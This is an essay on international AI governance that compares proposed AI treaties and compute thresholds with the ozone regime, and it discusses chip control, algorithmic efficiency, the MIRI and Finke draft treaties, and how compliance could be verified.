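The California and New York laws require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law limits how capable a model can be. The laws are fairly shallow by the standard of Downs and his coauthors, because leading companies were already publishing such plans. They also haven't yet been tested by a change of government. California's first test comes in January, when Gavin Newsom, who signed its law, leaves office.

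Colorado rewrote its broad AI law before the law took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it, but no court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's criticism that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed the original law, also signed its replacement, so a state can weaken a law without a change of governing party.

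In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord fails the first test of durability because nobody can enforce it.

The FRONTIER Act could give some of these promises legal force. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Even with 56 senators, Democrats will need at least four more votes to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto it.

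The talks with China are at an even earlier stage. In September the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

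Sharing methods may be difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. An incident channel requires less of both, since a government can report an accident without explaining how its best systems work.

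After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes. Neither account amounts to a text that one government could accuse the other of breaking.

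The Vienna Convention on ozone also began as little more than a promise to cooperate, but the United States was already asking other countries to restrict CFCs. By contrast, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

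## Whether AI has a point of control like CFC production

Governments could end CFC production because they knew exactly what to limit and where to find it. Five features of the gases helped:

- A treaty could list them by name.
- A small number of companies made nearly all of them.
- A kilogram of a given CFC did as much harm in 1996 as in 1987.
- Nearly every use had a substitute or got one within a few years.
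- Scientists could detect illegal production by measuring the open air.

An AI treaty would need something to limit, as the Montreal Protocol limited CFC production. Developers train a model by using specialized chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They then run the finished model for users, a step called inference. A government could try to control the chips, large training runs, the weights or the deployment of finished models.

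| | Easy to define | Few producers | Fixed harm per unit | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Advanced chips and the machines that make them** | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly |
| **Large training runs** | Yes | Yes, for now | No | Partly |
| **Model weights** | Yes | Not once released | No | No |
| **Deployment** | No | Only for closed models | No | Partly |

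Weights are the hardest to control because they are only a file. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and that nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development.

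Controlling deployment is easier while a company keeps the weights on its own servers, because the company can refuse requests and cut off users. It loses that control if the weights leak. Controls on deployment also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Counting chips

Chips are the closest match to CFCs. A small number of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make virtually all advanced AI chips. Production also depends on a few suppliers for fast memory and on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. The biggest data centers use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, so satellite images and electricity records can reveal them.

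Limiting chips may slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. CFCs in old refrigerators leaked away and could not produce more CFCs, but old chips can train new models. Smuggled chips may leave no records. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough for at least two of the largest training runs.

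Barnett recommends putting tamper-resistant location trackers in new chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Both measures would be much easier to introduce before the chips spread further.

### The thresholds in existing laws

Existing laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve most duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size.

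A fixed compute threshold will apply to more and more models as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Many of them may be unremarkable by then, but regulators would still have to spend time on them.

### Why the thresholds wear out

The opposite problem is more serious: a compute threshold can miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability.

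If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ⁿ after *n* years. The last column below uses an estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take them around 190 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after three years | Falls below the EU line after | 16 H100s could do it in a year after |
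|---|---|---|---|
| **3-fold** | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months | 4.8 years |
| **6-fold** | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months | 2.9 years |
| **10-fold** | 10²³ | 12 months | 2.3 years |
| **60-fold** | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months | 1.3 years |

Nothing like this happened with CFCs. The equivalent would have been chemists repeatedly finding ways to destroy the same amount of ozone with a third as much gas.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models, and the paper on compute slowdowns gets about 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a range of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes this method as quite unreliable. The 60-fold figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measured how much less compute later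 models needed to match earlier ones on a set of tests. Some of that gain may come from developers tuning their models to the tests. In *the least understood driver of ai progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that the compute needed falls several times a year and possibly tenfold or more. The bottom row of the table is therefore an extreme case, and none of these rates is guaranteed to last three years.

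*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers the best argument against this pessimism. It suggests that two changes in model design and training account for most of the efficiency improvement between 2017 and 2023, and that both save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. If so, a developer with a few chips gains much less than the averages suggest. A cap on large runs would then also slow the improvement that makes the cap less effective over time. But this evidence relies partly on extrapolation and provides little information about the methods developers have adopted since 2023.

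Regulators can lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament, which resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. But the treaty's members could stop lowering the limit on CFCs once it reached zero, while an AI threshold would have to keep falling and could eventually apply to home computers.

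### Compute after training

A developer can also improve a model without a large new training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods described by Pistillo and Villalobos: retraining a smaller model for a particular purpose, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The first method typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The last requires no training, and no existing threshold counts it.

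Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. However, Barnett notes that a model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computing power may still need a large data center, which inspectors could already be watching.

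Open release makes AI harder to control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of the leading Chinese models are free to download, so a government that decides a new capability is too dangerous may have less than a year before anyone can download a model with a similar one.

### Would a less capable system do?

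For many people, existing AI models would be an adequate substitute for more capable ones. Most treaty proposals would let people keep using existing models and would allow narrower systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools, so someone who uses AI to draft letters would lose little. The larger loss would be future benefits, such as new medicines that a more capable system might help discover, and nobody can estimate those well.

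Better-tested models are another possible substitute, since users would get nearly the same product a little later. But competition can undermine this substitute. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can raise overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. The danger is greatest when competitors are closely matched.

Rivalry also makes a less capable system less valuable. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food cold even if a neighbor has a better one, but an army or a software company cares whether its AI is better than its rival's. Suppose a new model gives a country 5 units of benefit in ordinary use, and a country loses another 20 if only its rival has the model. A country that gives up the model alone loses 25, but if both countries give it up, each loses only 5. A treaty could therefore greatly reduce the loss from restraint,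 provided each country can tell whether the other is cheating.

Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace of AI development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

Waiting may also make AI harder to restrict. CFC substitutes got better and cheaper after governments set limits. Meanwhile, AI companies are spending heavily on data centers because they expect more capable models, and businesses and armed forces are coming to depend on AI.

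### Two proposed treaties

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would limit training compute to stop anyone from building AI far more intelligent than people until it is safe, which the researchers think could take decades. Finke assumes a similar limit but focuses on how such a treaty should end.

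| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| **First members** | United States and China | NATO countries and China |
| **Limit** | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | A cap on training compute, at a level left open |
| **Duration** | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| **Leaving** | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its large chip clusters | 4 months' notice |

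By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. They compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its members scrap warships. But nobody can scrap model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the draft agreement instead forbids anyone to retrain those models with more than 10²³ operations.

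Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s to a declared site. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for each training run between the two thresholds. If they suspected cheating, they could demand access to other sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Members would also offer asylum to people who reported violations.

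This treaty would limit AI training runs much as the Montreal Protocol limited CFC production. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that a cap on compute would become less effective over time, because better data and algorithms would allow progress to continue. Scher and his coauthors therefore also want to restrict research. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for inspectors to interview.

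The research ban is the proposal's biggest departure from the ozone treaty, which succeeded partly by encouraging research into substitutes. Nuclear history gives little reason for confidence in such a ban. Hatz notes that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited success in keeping fission discoveries secret before the atomic bomb, and that Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project. Interviews would also miss much of the banned research if AI systems started doing it themselves.

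Another objection is that inspectors who track chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and his coauthors reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but that argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence could arrive soon. The draft treaty also gives the United States and China a veto over every important decision and denies advanced chips to countries that don't join. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Smaller countries could similarly object that this treaty would preserve American and Chinese dominance.

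"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz reviews, is meant to make such a club more attractive. Members would regulate AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The plan combines incentives similar to those of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban and its fund for poorer countries.

The enforcement terms are the least convincing part of the MIRI draft. As a last resort, members could attack data centers, even in a country that had left the treaty. Such a threat might deter a small country, but an attack on an American or Chinese data center could start a nuclear war. It is also hard to believe that either government would hand over its chips when it left the treaty.

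Finke's four months' notice is more realistic. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. But a short notice period makes it easier for a member to leave and race ahead. Members would use the treaty's first five years to agree on when to relax the cap. Unlike the Vienna Convention on ozone, Finke's treaty would impose limits from the start.

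None of the eight earlier agreements Finke surveys, including the ozone treaties, specifies what would end it. The ozone treaties had little need for such a provision because few people want CFCs back, but an AI treaty needs one because many of its members would still want what it forbids.

### Who would catch a cheater?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: finding the chips, showing that nobody is using them for a large training run, and checking that test results are genuine. Finding the chips is the easiest. Showing that they aren't being used for a large training run requires a way to tell training from inference without exposing company or military secrets, and the technology for this is at an early stage. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips in front of one another's inspectors, but they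 would also lose the use of existing AI.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) shows that countries can secretly violate a treaty that lacks good inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected one plan for verifying that treaty, partly to protect companies' secrets. Even where inspectors exist, outsiders may find the evidence first. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, much as independent scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11. These cases are a good argument for protecting informants in AI, since scientists cannot detect a hidden training run by sampling the air.

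Negotiators could instead ban only what they can already verify, as they did in 1963. They might cap training in the largest data centers and leave smaller runs, research and inference alone. This would require far less intrusive inspections and no control over what scientists study, and it would probably be easier to agree on. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a general trade-off between strict rules and wide membership.

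The 1963 treaty reduced fallout because the easiest tests to detect also caused most of the contamination. For now, the largest AI training runs are the most visible and probably the most dangerous. But training an equally capable model with fewer chips does not make it any safer, whereas moving a nuclear test underground greatly reduced the fallout.

A limited cap would therefore work best if governments agreed on it quickly. Kyoto took about three years to negotiate and then more than seven to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall more than 2,000-fold in those seven years. But treaties can move much faster. Montreal took effect sixteen months after adoption, and the test ban less than three months after negotiations ended.
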